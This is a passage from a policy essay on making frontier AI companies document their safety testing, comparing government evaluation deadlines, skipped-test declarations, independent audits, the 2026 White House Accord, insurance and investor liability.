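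OpenAI proposed a federal framework of its own that June, including a mandatory evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI couldn't block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

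Without the deadline, a slow agency could hold up every new model. But a developer could use up the review period by sending documents late. The agency could prevent this by starting the review period only when it has a complete file, much as the FDA can refuse to review an incomplete new drug application.

### Declaring which tests a company skipped

A law could require each company to list the tests it didn't run, so that readers could tell a skipped test from a withheld result. This would address the second stage of follow-through, doing the assessment.

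On its own, though, the statement could make skipping a test more attractive. In the earlier example, half the companies had no results, publishing was free and buyers paid every silent company 41. If companies had to say truthfully whether they had tested, buyers could tell silent companies with results from untested ones, and all but the very worst of those with results would have to publish. Buyers would pay the untested companies their average score, 50. A company that expected a score in the 20s could then get 50 by not testing, up from 41 without the statement.

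Buyers would presumably learn to treat an untested model as a bad sign, but that could take a while, and many AI customers give safety little attention. A better version would fix the list of tests in advance and require a reason for each omission. Otherwise a company could leave its most awkward gaps off the list by claiming it never considered those tests relevant.

Clinical trials are also a useful model because sponsors register each trial near its start and list the outcomes they plan to measure, so others can see when a result is missing. An AI developer could file its test plan before it sees any scores. The developer could still run a weak version of each test, such as one that doesn't give the model the tools a real attacker would use, and it would take an expert with access to the model to catch this.

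### Outside audit

An outside auditor can check whether the company ran its tests properly and whether its report is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for this. The plan would give auditors secure access to non-public information and have them examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

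Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

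Current outside testing falls well short of a financial audit. According to the paper, outside testers rarely or never see a model's training data or internal workings, and they often get days or weeks for work that would take months in aviation. Companies sometimes change a model halfway through testing. The contracts are confidential and differ between jobs, so readers often can't tell what a tester was allowed to examine or publish.

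Testers also depend on the company's goodwill for access to its next model, which gives them a reason to soften harsh findings. They don't always do so. METR, for example, repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in its reviews of the company. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and a company with more to hide might not invite anyone.

There aren't many auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to test frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluation only if a company can find a qualified evaluator, so companies could use the shortage as an excuse to skip it.

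Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or hope to audit their developers, so they would gain from mandatory audits. But they acknowledge that the existing work is poor, and they warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on its client for future work has a reason to report good news. Brundage and colleagues cite the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best.

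The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where the state requires many factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 factories. Some continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also re-measured pollution at some factories to check the auditors' work, and later paid auditors more for accurate readings.

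Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment rule and how much from the repeat measurements. AI would also be harder to audit this way, because auditors can reasonably disagree about whether a model would try to deceive its developer, while anyone with the right equipment can measure a smokestack again. Assigning auditors at random is also less practical when there are only a handful and they specialise in different risks. A central fund to pay auditors and repeat checks on a sample of audits would be easier to copy.

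Brundage and colleagues suggest other safeguards, including standard contracts, mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before someone can move between an auditor and an AI company. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the US, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Even with a good auditor, companies could still evade scrutiny by narrowing the audit, for instance to one model, or by keeping most of the findings private.

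### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, promising to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 White House commitments, are not among the six.

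Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control. A company has its own controls on what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. The original text gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to these, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

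| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

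Each company chooses its own auditor. The Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire" one. The accord's own phrase is "partner with", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Neither text specifies who pays, so the company presumably will. This arrangement, with no central fund or repeat measurements, is the one that failed in Gujarat.

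The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no reporting deadline. But a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and, as Stan points out, the accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The minimum standards due in January are the companies' own internal ones, and the deadline for the board meeting is only a target.

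The accord also does little for public documentation. The auditor reports to the board committee, and of the five dated promises, only the one about technical controls calls for an announcement. An internal team and a board committee could make it harder for managers to skip a test, because more people inside the company would know, but readers of the safety report might never find out.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms similarly. The accord isn't binding in the sense that matters here, because it creates no new legal requirement and no one can fine a company for missing a deadline. The administration could still embarrass a company that misses one, and the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the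 steps into law.

### Someone else's standards

An audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies, and AI companies mostly write their own standards. Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. In the US, a non-profit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees the board.

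She also mentions a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for the government to decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Competition might produce better methods, but developers who could choose among these bodies would tend to pick a lenient one unless the government revoked licences for poor work.

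An outside standard would mainly fix incomplete documents. If every company had to report the same tests in the same format, any missing result would be obvious, and nobody would have to build a template to score completeness. Companies could no longer lower their own thresholds shortly before a launch.

Companies can influence a standard even when an independent body sets it. In 1994 the accounting board dropped a plan to make companies count employee stock options as an expense, after heavy lobbying by business and pressure from the Senate. It adopted the rule ten years later. AI developers would have even more influence, because much of the expertise is inside their companies. The accord leaves them in charge of the work, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly and draw up standards themselves.

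### Customers and insurers

A large customer can demand documentation without waiting for a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter terms for areas such as health and defence. A company that wants the contract then has a reason to finish the report on time, and the buyer can refuse to pay if it doesn't. The same contract terms could give AI users such as hospitals and ministries the facts about a model that they need for their own impact assessments.

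A government that makes documentation a condition of purchase may waive it if it wants the product badly enough. A developer could also document a special version for the government and say little about the one everyone else uses. Unless the contract requires publication, the government may get a full report while the public gets a summary. Purchasing rules also have no effect on a developer that gives its model away.

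Insurance works in a similar way. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has its own reason to want accurate information about the risk, and it can charge a careless company more. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could employ auditors. They also want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the government to carry explicit cover.

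If insurers required a self-assessment as a condition of coverage, companies would have a reason to do it and keep it current, at least for common and fairly small losses. Insurers are less useful for catastrophes, because their losses stop at the policy limit. If a policy pays up to $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. A rich developer could also go without insurance unless a law or a customer required it. Insurers also normally keep what they learn confidential.

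### Staff who know what is missing

Doing the assessment and describing it accurately are the two stages that outsiders find hardest to see. A safe way for employees to report a dropped test or a missing result would help with both.

California protects only some of the relevant staff, and a company could get around such protections by keeping test results within a small group, where an employee who wants to stay anonymous would be easy to identify. It would help if each safety report named the person who approved it internally, because employees would know whose statement to challenge and that person would have more reason to ask questions before signing.

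Federal securities law, unlike California's AI law, offers some employees a financial reward for reporting violations. Someone who gives the SEC original information about a violation, such as a company misleading its investors, can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. But the SEC protects investors, so an employee whose company skipped a safety test would have to show that the company had misled investors about it.

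### Misleading investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave investors a new reason to check its safety claims. If the company made a materially false statement in the documents for its share sale, investors who bought those shares can sue without proving that it meant to mislead them. For later statements, including those in a safety report, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result.

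Investors' losses from a false safety statement can be far larger than the fines in AI laws. Suppose investors bought $10 billion of a company's shares, and the price fell by 5% when they learned that a safety statement was false. They would lose $500 million, which is 500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Regulators have punished companies for misleading investors about safety. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges over its statements about the 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The SEC found that Boeing had reassured the public about the plane after the first crash, although it knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings.

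Investor liability mainly makes what companies publish more accurate. It does much less to make them publish, because saying nothing is usually legally safe. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court decided that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A company that writes "we tested for cyber risks" and hides a failed test could be liable, but it probably wouldn't be if it never mentioned cyber risks.

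Careful wording can also protect a company from liability. Courts tend to treat vague phrases such as "committed to safety" as statements no investor would rely on, and a long list of warnings in a company's filings makes it harder for investors to argue that they were misled. Listed companies also get some protection for predictions if they include suitable warnings, although this doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering.

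Investors lose money when the share price falls, but a risk to other people may not affect that price until after a disaster. Shareholders might even prefer a fast launch to a careful one. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore sees liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for developers, as an important backstop to OpenAI's proposed framework. People who were harmed could then sue, but they would be compensated only if a court connected their injury to a particular model and the developer had enough money to pay.

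### The case for waiting

Many researchers who want better documentation don't want governments to specify its contents yet. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, Scott Singer and colleagues say that acting too early could lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave society exposed. They treat the law as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules, which is a reasonable defence of a law that leaves so much to the companies.

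The state of testing supports this caution. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability and that small differences in method can change a result. A law that required today's tests could keep companies paying for them after they stop being informative, as OpenAI's standard test for forbidden content did. Companies also don't yet make claims precise enough to audit, as Cotra objects. An auditor can't confirm that a risk is "acceptable" if nobody has defined the term.

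A fixed standard can miss some kinds of discrimination. New York's hiring law, for example, requires audits to compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. An employer could therefore publish an audit that found no disparities, even if the software rejected most older applicants.

The other worry is that heavier duties would make documents more guarded, because lawyers would cut the kind of admission that Anthropic has made in its voluntary reports. Brundage and colleagues add that media attacks on companies that report incidents can have a similar effect and can lead auditors to tone down their conclusions. They recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided companies remain responsible for harm.

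These are strong arguments against legislating a maximum score on a particular test, but weaker ones against requiring a company to publish on time, list the tests it skipped and let an outsider check the answers. Those duties don't depend on knowing which test is best. Similarly, the clinical-trial law requires a sponsor to report the result whether or not the drug worked, and regulators judge the drug separately.

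If hiding a poor result costs a company more in penalties than publishing it, the company has a financial reason to publish. Raising only the fine for false statements could have the opposite effect, because the safest response would be to say less. The fine for leaving out a section would have to rise as well.
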